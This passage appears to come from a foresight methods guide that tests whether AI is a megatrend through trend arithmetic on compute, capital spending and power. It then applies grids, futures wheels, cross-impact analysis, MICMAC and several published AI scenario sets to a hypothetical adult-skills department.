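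The premise about reach holds for the use of AI, but its development is far more concentrated, with a few large companies dominating the most advanced work. According to the Government Office for Science, ChatGPT grew from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025, about a tenth of the world's population. Quality also varies by language. Hobbs and colleagues report that AI systems do substantially worse at reasoning tasks in languages with little training data, so the same chatbot will probably reason less well in Hausa than in English.

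The premise about breadth also looks sound, though some of the support for it comes from forecasts. In 2021, ODNI analysts expected AI to benefit health care, transport, education and farming by 2040. By 2026, the Government Office for Science was reporting that AI had already transformed software development and cybersecurity, and that millions of people used it throughout the day. Physical work has changed less because general-purpose robots still struggle in unfamiliar surroundings. Building sites, for example, changed much less between 2020 and 2026 than software companies did.

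Duration is harder to establish. The department refused to call remote work a megatrend partly because the surge was only six years old, and mass use of AI chatbots is even more recent. Someone could date the trend from around 2010 instead, since developers have been increasing the computing power used for their leading models since at least then. But that is a trend in research, and it is weak evidence of how long people will use the products.

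A better argument is that AI use can spread even if the technology stops improving. In Hobbs and colleagues' stalled scenario, organisations keep adopting existing systems. This is plausible because adoption is slow. A hospital that buys an AI system in 2026 may need years to connect it to patient records, train staff and settle who is liable for its mistakes.

AI use is still fairly easy to reverse, as remote work was. Many employers could probably stop using AI in 2026, since they still have staff who can do the work without it. This will become harder as firms redesign jobs and stop hiring the juniors who used to learn those skills. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are already hard to withdraw because a government can't recall every copy.

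Developing more advanced systems would be easier to interrupt because it depends on a few companies, their investors and a supply of chips that governments can restrict. Local objections can also delay the data centres it needs. Hobbs and colleagues mention a project in Chile that paused because of concerns about water.

The argument is therefore fairly strong if "AI" means the worldwide use of AI, although the fourth premise will be more convincing in a few years. The argument gives much weaker support to the claim that AI will keep improving at its recent pace.

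### Testing the component trends

That pace has depended on several inputs and costs whose growth can be measured.

The first is training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. If fivefold growth continued for ten years, the total increase would be:

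5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

That is an almost ten-million-fold increase. With fourfold annual growth it would be about one-million-fold, and with sixfold growth about 60-million-fold, so modest uncertainty about the annual rate makes the result very uncertain.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the share of new supply needed for the largest training run doubles each year. If that share is 1% now, it would reach 64% after six years and 128% after seven, which is impossible because it exceeds the entire supply.

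Leading developers can take a larger share of the world's computing power, which lets their own computing power grow faster than the total for a while. Epoch AI finds that they don't yet use most of the total, but expects their share may become much larger within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on how fast manufacturers produce chips.

They have also trained models for longer, with training time growing about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. The increase over ten years would fall from almost ten million-fold to about 340,000-fold.

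Capital spending reaches a limit sooner. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reports that these companies' plans for the year were 77% above the previous year's spending. Not all of the money is for AI. At the same growth rate, their spending in 2031 would be:

$725 billion × 1.77⁵ ≈ $12.6 trillion

World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year. If it grows by 5% a year in money terms, it will reach about $153 trillion in 2031, and the four companies would be spending about 8% of it. Investment of all kinds, including houses, roads and power stations, is roughly a quarter of world output, so the four companies would account for about a third of all investment. By 2036 they would be spending $219 trillion a year, which is more than world output. Their spending therefore can't keep growing at this rate for the decade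 that the duration test requires.

A slower growth rate gives a more plausible figure. The Government Office for Science reports that capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. If spending doubled every two years from 2026, it would reach about $4.1 trillion in 2031, or just under 3% of world output. That is conceivable if AI earns enough to pay for it. But Epoch AI notes that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and thinks that speeding up the production of computing power from here would require dramatic economic changes.

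The price of a fixed capability has no such ceiling. That price depends partly on the amount of computing needed, which halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to Hobbs and colleagues. At that rate, a result that took $8 of computing would take $1 of computing two years later, even if chip prices stayed the same. These savings are hard to reverse because researchers don't forget better methods. Further savings are less certain, since researchers may already have found the easiest improvements. Meanwhile, the cost of the computing used to train frontier models rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. An employer may therefore pay less each year for the same capability while developers pay more to build each new system.

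Electricity use shows why growth and level need separate tests. Hobbs and colleagues report that the power used to train frontier models rose 2.3-fold a year from 2011 to 2025. Ten more years at that rate would take a 100-megawatt training run to more than 400 gigawatts, most of the average electricity demand of the United States. They expect power to start limiting the growth of training runs around 2030. For data centres as a whole, they cite a much more modest International Energy Agency forecast, in which data centres account for 20% of the growth in electricity demand in advanced economies up to 2030. Power stations and transmission lines last for decades, so data centres could keep using a lot of electricity long after their demand stops growing quickly.

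Adoption by firms can't grow forever either, because it can't exceed 100%. But if it stops growing because nearly every firm uses AI, the change has lasted. The evidence on how far firms have adopted AI is patchy. The Government Office for Science reports that revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has multiplied from year to year, but some of that revenue comes from consumers. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 29% of the Python code produced by American programmers in December 2024. That figure is old and comes from an occupation that took up AI early. Counts of adopters also hide large differences, since a firm may be counted whether one clerk drafts emails with a chatbot or the whole customer service department depends on one.

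The table separates the growth of each trend from what would remain if the growth stopped.

| Trend | Recent growth | After ten more years at that rate | What remains if growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fivefold a year | Almost ten million times as much | Trained models, and chips until they wear out |
| Capital spending by four companies | 77% in 2026 | $219 trillion a year | Data centres |
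| Computing needed for a fixed capability | Halved every eight months up to 2023 | About one 33,000th as much | The more efficient methods |
| Power used to train a frontier model | 2.3-fold a year | About 4,100 times as much | Power stations and transmission lines |
| Adoption by firms | Rising at uneven speeds | No more than 100% of firms | Firms that have reorganised around AI |

The growth rates of compute, spending and power all fail to meet the duration criterion for a megatrend. The use of AI can still meet it, because use depends mostly on the factors in the last column. A planner who treats AI as a megatrend because it is widely used therefore has no reason to assume that its inputs will also keep growing.

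### Whether one input can replace another

Someone can accept all of this arithmetic and still expect rapid progress, because developers don't need training compute to grow fivefold a year for a decade if they can get the same improvement in another way. They have switched methods before. Hobbs and colleagues attribute most progress in generative AI from 2012 to 2023 to larger models, more training compute and more data. From 2024, developers also trained models to reason step by step and gave them more computing power while they answered questions. Developers can also use more chips when training runs become too long, and have models generate and check some of the extra data they need.

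AI systems may also replace some of the work of the researchers who build them. Hobbs and colleagues had mixed evidence on this. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, developers finished 26% more tasks when they used coding assistants. In a different trial, AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although they believed they had worked faster. These trials used tools from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about what current systems can do.

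The main problem with this reply is that many of the substitutes also need computing power. Developers need it to train models to reason, to run them for longer and to generate new data. Hobbs and colleagues expected growth in the compute used for reasoning training to slow by 2026, as that compute approached the total available for training. They are also unsure how much algorithmic progress depends on growing compute. If researchers need ever larger experiments to find improvements, a shortage of chips would slow that progress too.

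A substitute may also produce narrower progress. Reasoning training seems to generalise less well than the earlier method of training on vast amounts of text. It works best where software can easily check answers, as in mathematics and coding. If progress came mainly from this method, programmers might see their work change every year, while care-home managers noticed much less change.

The possibility of substitution shows that a slowdown in one input needn't stop AI progress. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that planners can't get a comprehensive picture of the future by extrapolating one or even a few indicators, and that applies to predictions of a stall as much as to predictions of a boom. But one successful change of method, around 2024, is too little evidence to predict how quickly the next substitute will arrive or how well it will work. AI will probably keep improving over the next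 decade, but the pace is too uncertain to be the same in every scenario.

The department can therefore divide AI into a given and two uncertainties, much as it divided globalisation. The given might be that employers in this country will use AI at least as widely between 2026 and 2036 as they do now. This is a modest claim, but someone could still dispute it and later check it. The uncertainties are how quickly AI systems improve and how much work employers hand over to them. The department should keep these separate because, as the Government Office for Science points out, high capability could coexist with low adoption if access, law or workplace culture gets in the way. For example, an AI system might be able to do most of a payroll clerk's job, but her employer might still want someone trained to do it.

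## Mapping megatrends onto strategic challenges

The adult-skills department now takes as given that its country's workforce will age and that employers will use AI at least as widely over the next decade as they do today. A minister can't decide what to do from these trends alone, because a megatrend becomes a strategic challenge only when someone considers it in light of a particular organisation's aims. Ageing, for example, is a cost to the pensions ministry but a growing market for a maker of hearing aids.

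Suppose the department wants adults who lose their jobs to be back in work within a year at close to their old pay, and also wants to stay within its budget. Ageing makes the first aim harder to meet if the colleges' courses suit people of thirty better than people of fifty-eight.

Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, counts a problem as a policy challenge only if today's policies or institutions might be unprepared for it or unable to deal with it. If the colleges already taught thousands of people over 55 and most of them found jobs, further ageing would mean more of the same work and wouldn't count as a policy challenge. A well-stated challenge therefore includes the driver, the aim it threatens and the current policy or institution that might not cope.

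### A grid of megatrends against responsibilities

The simplest way to find challenges needs only a list of megatrends and a list of the organisation's responsibilities. The team writes the megatrends down the side of a table and the responsibilities across the top. In each cell, someone writes a sentence about what the megatrend would change for that responsibility, or leaves the cell empty. The output is a set of candidate challenges, each with an official who would have to deal with it. Part of the department's grid might look like this:

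| Megatrend | Paying for courses | Approving course content | Advising people who lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing workforce | Older learners have fewer working years in which to earn back the cost of a long course | | Advisers will meet more people who last applied for a job thirty years ago |
| Wide use of AI by employers | More people may need a course in the same year | Courses may teach tasks that employers have given to software | Advisers may not know which office jobs still have vacancies |
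| Climate change | | Employers will want more people who can install heat pumps | |

The European Commission's megatrends engagement tool covers one issue at a time, so the department would have to repeat the exercise for each of its responsibilities to fill a grid. The Joint Research Centre piloted a tool of this kind at a one-day workshop, and an annex to its report on the workshop contains 60-second pitches to Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president. The megatrends tool was still in the Competence Centre on Foresight's *Collection of Foresight Engagement Tools* in September 2026.

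In the European Commission's training slides, a group chooses an issue and draws three or four of the 14 megatrend cards at random. Each member decides alone where the megatrends belong on a poster, and then the group compares answers. The horizontal axis is relevance to the issue, and the vertical axis is how well the people concerned understand the megatrend's influence. The group picks out the megatrends that are highly relevant but not well understood and writes down their short- and long-term consequences. It then draws links between the megatrends and counts how many go into and out of each. Finally, it turns the less relevant ones into wild cards by asking what it would take for them to cause major disruption.

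This procedure finds neglected megatrends, which may not be the most important ones. The department's ministers talk about AI all the time, so a group would probably place it high on awareness and move on to another megatrend. That might help this department, but it would be a poor way to divide a budget. The random draw also means that a group drawing four of the 14 cards has a 71% chance of missing any particular megatrend, including ageing.

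The vertical axis on the Joint Research Centre's poster is also ambiguous, because it covers both how well the target group understands the megatrend and how much evidence links it to the issue. Most people have heard that AI will replace clerks, but the evidence is disputed, so a participant could reasonably place this trend at the top or the bottom.

Policy Horizons Canada pairs drivers with "system elements", the parts of the system under study that could change. For the department, these might include how employers recruit and who looks after children while a parent studies. How employers recruit has a large effect on whether retraining works, but it wouldn't appear in a grid of responsibilities because no official in the department is responsible for it. A team could start with system elements to find such problems, then use responsibilities to decide who should act. Policy Horizons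 Canada calls the choice of drivers and elements an art, and suggests trying several combinations and imagining how each pair would interact.

It also looks for challenges later than most manuals suggest. Its participants write the scenarios first, then imagine living in each one and ask which of today's policies would work badly there. The argument for waiting is that challenges found beforehand tend to reflect the future people already expect. But a team can't judge which drivers matter to it until it has thought about its aims. The department could work out the challenges from its givens now, since the givens will be the same in every scenario, and treat any challenge that depends on an uncertainty as provisional.

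### The futures wheel

Each cell in the grid describes a direct effect, but many effects reach an organisation indirectly. The futures wheel, a method the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies credits to the futurist Jerome Glenn, helps people trace these indirect effects. They start with a single change and draw a branching map of its consequences.

A group writes the change in the middle of a large sheet and imagines that it has already happened. They write its immediate effects in a ring around it and draw a line from the centre to each. When the ring is full, they ask what would follow from each effect and write the answers in a second ring. GO-Science puts dates on the rings, starting at one year and ending at 5 to 20 years. In one of its cases, a local housing association used wheels to look further ahead than its usual one year and found some unintended consequences of its own plans.

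Muench, Asikainen and colleagues (2026) give more detailed instructions in *Explore the futures*. They recommend groups of four to seven people. Each person suggests one or two effects under each of five headings (social, technological, economic, environmental and political), and the group keeps the two most interesting under each heading. That leaves ten effects in the first ring. If each effect leads to two more, the second ring has 20 and the third has 40. Muench and colleagues usually stop at the third ring so that people don't get tired. Policy Horizons Canada draws similar diagrams with up to five rings, and at the same rate the fifth would have 160 effects.

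Each effect must follow directly from the one before it, and participants should ignore the centre once they have moved outwards. For example, the department could start with large employers no longer hiring junior office staff. As a result, people who have retrained as bookkeepers can't find a first job. Adults then stop signing up for bookkeeping courses, and the colleges dismiss the teachers. On another branch, firms without juniors run short of experienced accountants a few years later and offer to pay for training. If the department cuts its bookkeeping courses because of the first branch, it might need them again when the shortage comes.

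Muench and colleagues accept contradictions like this. In their example, closer scrutiny of governments could increase trust by letting people see what ministers do, or reduce it by exposing more scandals. They also say another group could draw a different wheel from the same starting point.

The wheel gives no indication of which effects are likely. Suppose each link in a chain has a 60% chance of happening if the previous one has happened. The chance of reaching the third ring along that chain is:

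0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22%

The department should therefore use the outer rings to raise questions and shouldn't plan around any single effect in them. A dismissed bookkeeping teacher is hard to replace, so that chain deserves a closer look even at 22%.

### The impact–uncertainty matrix

After completing a grid and a few wheels, the department may have thirty drivers and far too many possible effects. The impact–uncertainty matrix, which teams use to pick out their critical uncertainties, shortens the list of drivers and divides it into givens and uncertainties. GO-Science suggests concentrating on the three to five drivers that matter most.

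The placement depends on how the team words each driver, and two manuals give opposite advice. GO-Science recommends including the direction of change in the name. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies recommends neutral names, such as "impact of automation on jobs" rather than "job loss from automation". Each rule suits a different kind of driver. The department needs to state the direction of ageing because every scenario will assume the same ageing trend. But calling an uncertainty "job loss from automation" would assume the outcome that the scenarios are supposed to vary.

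Without a measure of importance, people will rank drivers by how often they read about them. In GO-Science's Net Zero Society project, participants judged drivers by their effect on Britain's greenhouse gas emissions and energy consumption. The department could judge them by their effect on the number of adults who would need retraining, or on the share of its learners who are in work a year later.

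Uncertainty is harder to judge. RIVM points out that it has several parts, including how predictable a development is and how far experts agree about it. RIVM also separates a lack of knowledge about what will happen from disagreement about what should happen. Whether the public should pay for a 63-year-old to retrain is a question of the second kind. More research won't settle it, so the department should take it to ministers rather than place it on the grid.

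People also tend to call a driver certain because they dislike one of its possible outcomes, and the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies warns against this. For instance, a college principal might insist that adults will always want to learn in a classroom, because her buildings would be worth much less if they didn't.

GO-Science suggests that several groups fill in the matrix separately and compare the results. Suppose one group in the department marks public finances as certain because the cost of pensions and care will rise, while another marks them as uncertain because nobody knows how much future governments will tax or borrow. Comparing the results reveals that the groups used one label for two drivers. The department can then treat the rising cost of pensions and care as a given and the money left for adult skills as an uncertainty.

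The main weakness of the matrix is that the group judges each driver separately. In RIVM's example, high economic growth might come with high immigration, which would affect the labour market. Two drivers in the same corner may therefore be parts of one development. A driver may also have a modest direct effect on the organisation but set off others that matter a great deal. To notice this, a team has to compare the drivers with one another.

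### Cross-impact analysis with probabilities

Cross-impact analysis measures how much one event changes the chance of another. The American forecasters Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised it in 1966 and used it in a game for Kaiser Aluminum, in which players rolled a die to decide whether an event had happened and then changed the odds of other events. In morphological analysis, by contrast, a team lists combinations of outcomes and removes the inconsistent ones.

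The inputs are a list of events, a probability for each, and a judgement of how each event would change the probability of the others. For example, the department might ask a panel about two events that could happen by 2031:

- capability: AI systems can do most of a payroll clerk's job;
- adoption: a third of large employers have handed their payroll to AI.

The panel gives capability a 50% chance and adoption a 30% chance. It also thinks that adoption would have a 50% chance if capability happened. These answers determine the chance of adoption without capability, here called *x*:

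0.30 = (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × *x*)

*x* = 0.10

The panel may not have realized that its answers imply a 10% chance that employers hand over payroll to systems that can't do most of the job. If it had put adoption at 70% given capability, its answers would have contradicted each other. The probability of capability and adoption together would have been 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, which is more than the 30% it gave for adoption overall, so the panel would have had to revise at least one estimate.

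With more events, the analyst uses a computer program. It picks an event at random, uses a random number to determine whether the event happens, and adjusts the probabilities of the others. It repeats this until every event has an outcome, which gives one possible future. After thousands of runs, the analyst takes the share of runs in which each event happened as its revised probability. The analyst can then change one input and repeat the simulation. In the payroll example, raising the chance of capability from 50% to 80% raises the chance of adoption to 42%.

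For ten events, the panel must make 90 judgements about how one event would change the chance of another, and most people find this hard when they have barely thought about the first event. Because the method considers events only in pairs, it can also miss effects that need three events together, as when employers adopt AI only if it is capable, cheap and legal.

### Godet's MICMAC

Michel Godet's version of cross-impact analysis requires less of the experts, who judge only how strongly each driver acts on each of the others and don't give probabilities. Duperrin and Godet used an early form of it in *Méthode de hiérarchisation des éléments d'un système* to study nuclear energy in its social setting. They objected that most economic forecasts relied on a few easily measured variables, while the processes being forecast involved many qualitative ones.

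Godet's followers call this structural analysis. Its best-known procedure is MICMAC, a French acronym for a cross-impact matrix that the analyst multiplies to classify the drivers. *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*, by Arcade, Godet and colleagues, pairs MICMAC with a method for studying what the people and organisations involved want. Futuribles' *Defining the system and analysing its dynamics* presents structural analysis as more systematic than discussing the connections informally. Both use structural analysis to find the variables that drive the rest of the system.

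Teams do this mainly to shorten the list. According to the Red Team Analysis Society's *Revisiting influence analysis*, people can combine only a few variables in their heads, but cutting the number can bring back biases or simplify the model until it is useless. MICMAC gives teams a rule for choosing which variables to keep.

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the drivers.
2. Score the direct effect of each driver on every other. On the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' scale, 0 is no impact, 1 is limited, 2 is medium and 3 is strong and direct.
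3. Add up each row to find how strongly the driver acts on the others, and each column to find how strongly the others act on it.
4. Multiply the matrix by itself to include indirect effects, and rank the drivers again.

The output is two rankings of the drivers, one by influence and one by dependence. Drivers that influence many others but depend on few are the ones to watch most closely.

### The department's matrix

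Suppose the department's staff choose four drivers and agree on these scores. Each row acts on the columns.

| Driver | AI capability | Employer adoption | Ageing workforce | Public finances | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Employer adoption | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Ageing workforce | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Public finances | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Column sum | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | |

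The staff give capability a 3 for its effect on adoption because employers buy systems that can do useful work. Adoption has a small effect on capability, since customers' money helps to pay for new systems, and a larger one on public finances through wages, taxes and benefits. Ageing strongly affects public finances through pensions and care, and weakly affects adoption because firms that can't find workers may turn to software. Public finances affect adoption slightly, since hospitals and councils are employers too.

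Ageing has the highest direct influence, at 4. Its column sum is 0 because nothing in the matrix influences it, as one would expect of a megatrend that is very hard to reverse.

To include indirect effects, the department multiplies the matrix by itself, which adds up all the routes that take exactly two steps. The score of a route is the product of its two scores. AI capability has two routes:

- capability → adoption → public finances: 3 × 2 = 6
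- capability → adoption → capability: 3 × 1 = 3

These add up to 9. Ageing has three:

- ageing → adoption → capability: 1 × 1 = 1
- ageing → adoption → public finances: 1 × 2 = 2
- ageing → public finances → adoption: 3 × 1 = 3

These add up to 6. The same calculation gives 5 for adoption and 3 for public finances, so AI capability now leads.

| Driver | Direct influence | Two-step influence | Two-step influence if capability's effect on adoption is 2 |
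|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Employer adoption | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Ageing workforce | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Public finances | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The last column shows that changing one score would remove that lead. If the staff had given capability a 2 for its effect on adoption, capability and ageing would have tied at 6. A 2 is easy to defend, because employers may leave capable systems unused for legal or cultural reasons.

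Of the 16 one-point changes that the scale allows to this matrix, six produce a tie between capability and ageing, and the other ten leave capability in the lead. Capability gets 3 of its 9 points from the route that leads back to itself. A team that left out such loops would find capability and ageing tied at 6 without changing any scores.

Godet's full procedure continues multiplying until the ranking stops changing, but this ranking never does. With three-step routes, capability and adoption tie at 15 and ageing has 14. With four-step routes, capability leads again with 45 and ageing has 30. The pattern then repeats, so once the department counts indirect effects, capability is always first or joint first, but the order below it keeps changing.

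### Stating the challenges

The matrix doesn't refer to the department's aims, so its rankings don't yet identify strategic challenges. But the routes of influence suggest where those aims are at risk. AI capability has influence only through employer adoption, so the department has more reason to find out how employers use AI systems than to follow every new one. It might regularly ask a sample of employers which tasks they have handed over to AI, and could also use the answers as a signpost. Ageing affects the department no matter how fast AI improves.

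Public finances have the least influence of the four drivers but depend heavily on the others. Their column sum is 5, the same as adoption's, and rises to 10, the highest of the four, when the department counts two-step routes. A team that kept only the most influential drivers would have dropped public finances, the driver that threatens its budget.

The department could put three challenges to its ministers:

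- Colleges teach fixed courses, but employers may change what an office job involves while people are still studying for it. Some learners will then finish with skills that don't get them back into work at their old pay.
- More of the adults who lose their jobs will be over 55. A long course gives them little time to benefit before they retire, and the department has few short ones to offer.
- Ageing and AI adoption could both put pressure on public finances. If AI adoption also costs many people their jobs, the department may have to retrain more adults with less money.

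The third challenge is more speculative than the other two. MICMAC scores measure the strength of an effect but not its direction. Adoption's effect on public finances would score 2 whether AI reduced tax revenue by putting people out of work or increased it by making firms more profitable. The department should therefore treat this challenge as provisional and look at both possibilities in its scenarios. Even so, all three challenges are more useful to ministers than "AI" or "demographic change" because each describes something the present system can't do.

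### Opinion expressed as numbers

A critic could say that the exercise is opinion expressed as numbers. Nobody measured the effect of ageing on AI adoption. A few officials agreed to score it 1, and the arithmetic made their guess look like a finding. They also chose the four drivers, and any driver they left out cannot affect the result. Even Settanni, Heijungs and Srai (2022), in *Where have all the equations gone?*, class MICMAC as only "semi-quantitative".

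Multiplying the scores makes this worse, because it treats a 3 as three times as strong an effect as a 1, when the scores only rank the effects. If the department labelled its four grades 0, 3, 4 and 5, keeping the same order and the same judgements, ageing would lead capability by 36 to 35 in two-step influence. So the ranking depends partly on an arbitrary choice of labels.

A bigger matrix wouldn't help much. Four drivers need 12 scores, but forty need 1,560, and people filling in that many will give most of them little thought.

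Defenders of the method can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the scores are useful, because they expose disagreements and show which ones matter. Suppose one official scores capability's effect on adoption as 3 and another scores it as 2. In an ordinary meeting, they might both say that better AI will lead employers to use it more, and never notice that they disagree. The matrix shows that their disagreement decides whether capability leads alone, so it's worth spending a week on evidence about how quickly employers took up earlier systems. They can leave unresolved any disagreement about whether adoption's effect on capability is 0, 1 or 2, because capability leads in every case.

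RIVM similarly says that workshops on uncertainty can end in consensus or "agreed dissensus". Duperrin and Godet's complaint about forecasting also applies here. If the department scores only what it can measure, it will probably give too much weight to measurable factors such as last year's enrolments.

This is a good reason to use scoring to run a discussion, but not to publish the ranking. The argument also fails if the officials agree on each score before anyone writes it down, because the matrix then hides the disagreement it was supposed to reveal. They should score separately, keep everyone's numbers, and rerun the calculation with the highest and lowest score in each disputed cell.

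The numbers may not be necessary. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies says that describing how drivers could interact is sometimes more useful than scoring them. With only four drivers, the department could draw the arrows on a whiteboard and see that capability affects public finances through employers. It would probably miss some of these indirect effects if there were twenty drivers, and the calculation would be a reasonable way to find them.

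## From many uncertainties to a few AI scenarios

The adult-skills department has three main uncertainties: how quickly AI improves, how much work employers hand over to it, and how much money will be left for adult skills. If each has two possible outcomes, they combine into eight futures. Nine uncertainties would give 512. Ministers will read perhaps four or five scenarios, so the department has to leave most futures out.

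Teams that write AI scenarios have mainly used three methods to get from many uncertainties to a few scenarios. They cross two uncertainties in a grid, list every combination and remove the ones that don't make sense, or vary only how fast AI capabilities advance.

### Two uncertainties on a grid

The World Economic Forum used a grid for its scenarios about jobs in 2030. One axis is the pace of AI progress, either exponential or incremental. The other is workforce readiness, meaning how many workers have the skills for an economy that relies on AI.

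| | Widespread readiness | Limited readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential AI progress | Supercharged Progress: many occupations vanish, but new ones grow quickly | The Age of Displacement: firms automate faster than people can retrain |
| Incremental AI progress | Co-Pilot Economy: people and AI systems share the work | Stalled Progress: firms use AI to fill gaps left by scarce skilled staff |

A grid is easy to remember and produces four scenarios, so nobody has to choose among dozens. But it works best when the axes are independent, meaning the outcome on one does little to predict the outcome on the other. The Forum's narratives suggest these two axes are linked. In The Age of Displacement, automation has become much cheaper than retraining, so fast progress gives employers a reason not to train anyone. In the Co-Pilot Economy, early job losses prompt investment in training.

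Suppose exponential AI progress has a 50% chance. If widespread readiness also had a 50% chance regardless of how AI progressed, each of the four scenarios would have a 25% chance. But if exponential progress cut the chance of widespread readiness to 20%, Supercharged Progress would have a 10% chance and The Age of Displacement 40%, though the grid would still give them equal space. Unlikely scenarios can be worth planning for, but readers should know which ones they are.

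The readiness axis is also hard to measure. The Forum gives baselines for most of the indicators it expects to change, such as a 5% unemployment rate, but none for AI skills, because no standard global measure exists. Without one, it would be difficult to tell which half of the grid the world was entering.

Workforce readiness is also partly an outcome the department is trying to produce. A scenario with widespread readiness may therefore assume that the department's retraining plan has worked, which would make it a poor test of that plan. The Government Office for Science avoids this problem by leaving new UK government interventions out of its scenarios.

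A team using a grid also makes its biggest choice before drawing anything, when it picks two uncertainties as the axes. Six uncertainties give 15 possible pairs. The Forum calls the convergence of AI and robotics a critical uncertainty but doesn't give it an axis. For a department that trains bricklayers and care workers, robotics might matter more than general readiness for AI.

Scenarios at the same end of an axis can also share assumptions that aren't part of the axis. Both of the Forum's incremental scenarios include a fall in the value of AI companies in the mid-2020s, so none of the four scenarios covers slow progress without a crash or fast progress after one.

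### Listing every combination

Morphological analysis lets a team keep more than two uncertainties. In 2023 the Government Office for Science combined it with workshops with more than 70 experts. The team chose five critical uncertainties: AI capability, access to AI, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. It tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations it found implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought were the most diverse and informative.

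With five two-way uncertainties, testing outcomes in pairs takes more judgements than testing every combination. There are 10 pairs with four combinations of outcomes each, which makes 40 judgements, compared with 32 for whole futures. With nine uncertainties, testing pairs takes 144 judgements instead of 512, and a single inconsistent pair can rule out many futures at once.

The Centre for Future Generations worked at this larger scale between August 2024 and April 2025. It began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, then kept nine that it judged to be as causally independent of one another as possible. Each is a statement that is either true or false in a given future:

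- AI agents can reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps.
- AI can speed up AI research at least threefold.
- Guardrails prevent large-scale misuse.
- Developers have a method for making even very advanced systems share their goals (alignment).
- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
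- Anyone can download at least one very large model.
- The American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to win a race for AI.
- At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts dangerous AI development.

Two outcomes for each of nine parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre used rules to remove some of them. One rule excludes a race between the American and Chinese governments if AI cannot yet automate AI research. The Centre argued that governments probably wouldn't treat AI as such a high security priority without the rapid gains that automated research could bring.

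This rule fixes two parameters, with the race true and automated research false. The other seven can each take either value, so the rule removes:

2⁷ = 128 combinations

That leaves 512 − 128 = 384. One judgement about two parameters has removed a quarter of the possible futures.

The judgement is open to dispute, because governments can race towards a technology that nobody has built. The United States began the Manhattan Project partly because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, which Germany never did. The rule excludes futures that a finance ministry might want to consider, in which both governments spend heavily because they expect automated research but never get it.

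### What the other rules remove

The Centre gives three more rules. Together, the four leave:

2 × 7 × 3 × 5 = 210 combinations

The 2 comes from the agents parameter, which the rules don't restrict. The rules allow seven of the eight combinations of a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead and an international agreement. They allow three of the four combinations of downloadable models and guardrails, and five of the eight combinations of automated research, alignment and a government race.

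The rules all remove combinations in the same way, but for different reasons. One excludes futures that have neither automated research nor a solution to alignment. The world had neither in 2025, so this combination can hardly be implausible. The Centre excludes it because alignment matters less if AI never becomes very capable. The rule therefore works better as a way to merge futures that would lead to nearly the same story.

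Another rule excludes scenarios that combine a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead over China, unless there is an international agreement. This makes sense if the front-runner is American, because a company more than a year ahead of everyone can't be less than a year ahead of China. But a Chinese front-runner would meet both conditions, since the leading American developer would be behind China and therefore less than a year ahead of it. Read literally, the rule excludes every scenario in which a Chinese company leads by more than a year without an agreement.

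The last rule concerns downloadable models. The Centre says it left out futures in which such models exist without large-scale misuse because it thinks misuse is more relevant to policy, not because it considers those futures unlikely. The coded version of the rule does the opposite and removes the futures in which guardrails fail. This is probably a mistake, because one of the published scenarios is about hackers misusing a downloadable model. Both versions leave 210 combinations, but they have only 140 in common.

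Mistakes like these are a reason to publish the rules. The Centre published its definitions and coding, so an outsider can find a problem and work out how many futures it affects. That's much harder when workshop participants simply agree that a future is implausible.

### How much the experts decide

The Centre still had far more combinations than it could write up. It grouped them into about ten archetypes, based on which ones its team thought policymakers most needed to see, and asked 20 experts for feedback. Its first draft of an arms race ended in open conflict. Some experts thought that a long stand-off was also possible, so the Centre wrote both endings. The final set has five scenarios with two endings each:

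| Scenario | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A Bright Winter | Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | The Agent Economy | Silicon Blackmail |
| Arms Race | Hot War | Multipolar World |
| Diplomacy | Licensed Utopia | Unstable Pause |
| Take-off | The Cognitive Revolution | Loss of Control |

Expert choice also mattered in the British exercise. The consistency tests cut the scenarios from 32 to 13, which reduced the number of possible sets of five from 201,376 to 1,287, a drop of more than 99%. But the vote determined which of the remaining sets civil servants would use.

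Different experts would probably have chosen differently. The Forum consulted corporate strategy officers, and its scenarios are about productivity, talent and profit margins. The Centre deliberately excluded people with direct ties to industry from its expert group, and its parameters include alignment and an international agreement. Both choices suit the intended readers, but neither set of scenarios is a neutral sample of possible futures. A team could measure the effect by giving the same shortlist to two separate panels and counting how many of their choices matched.

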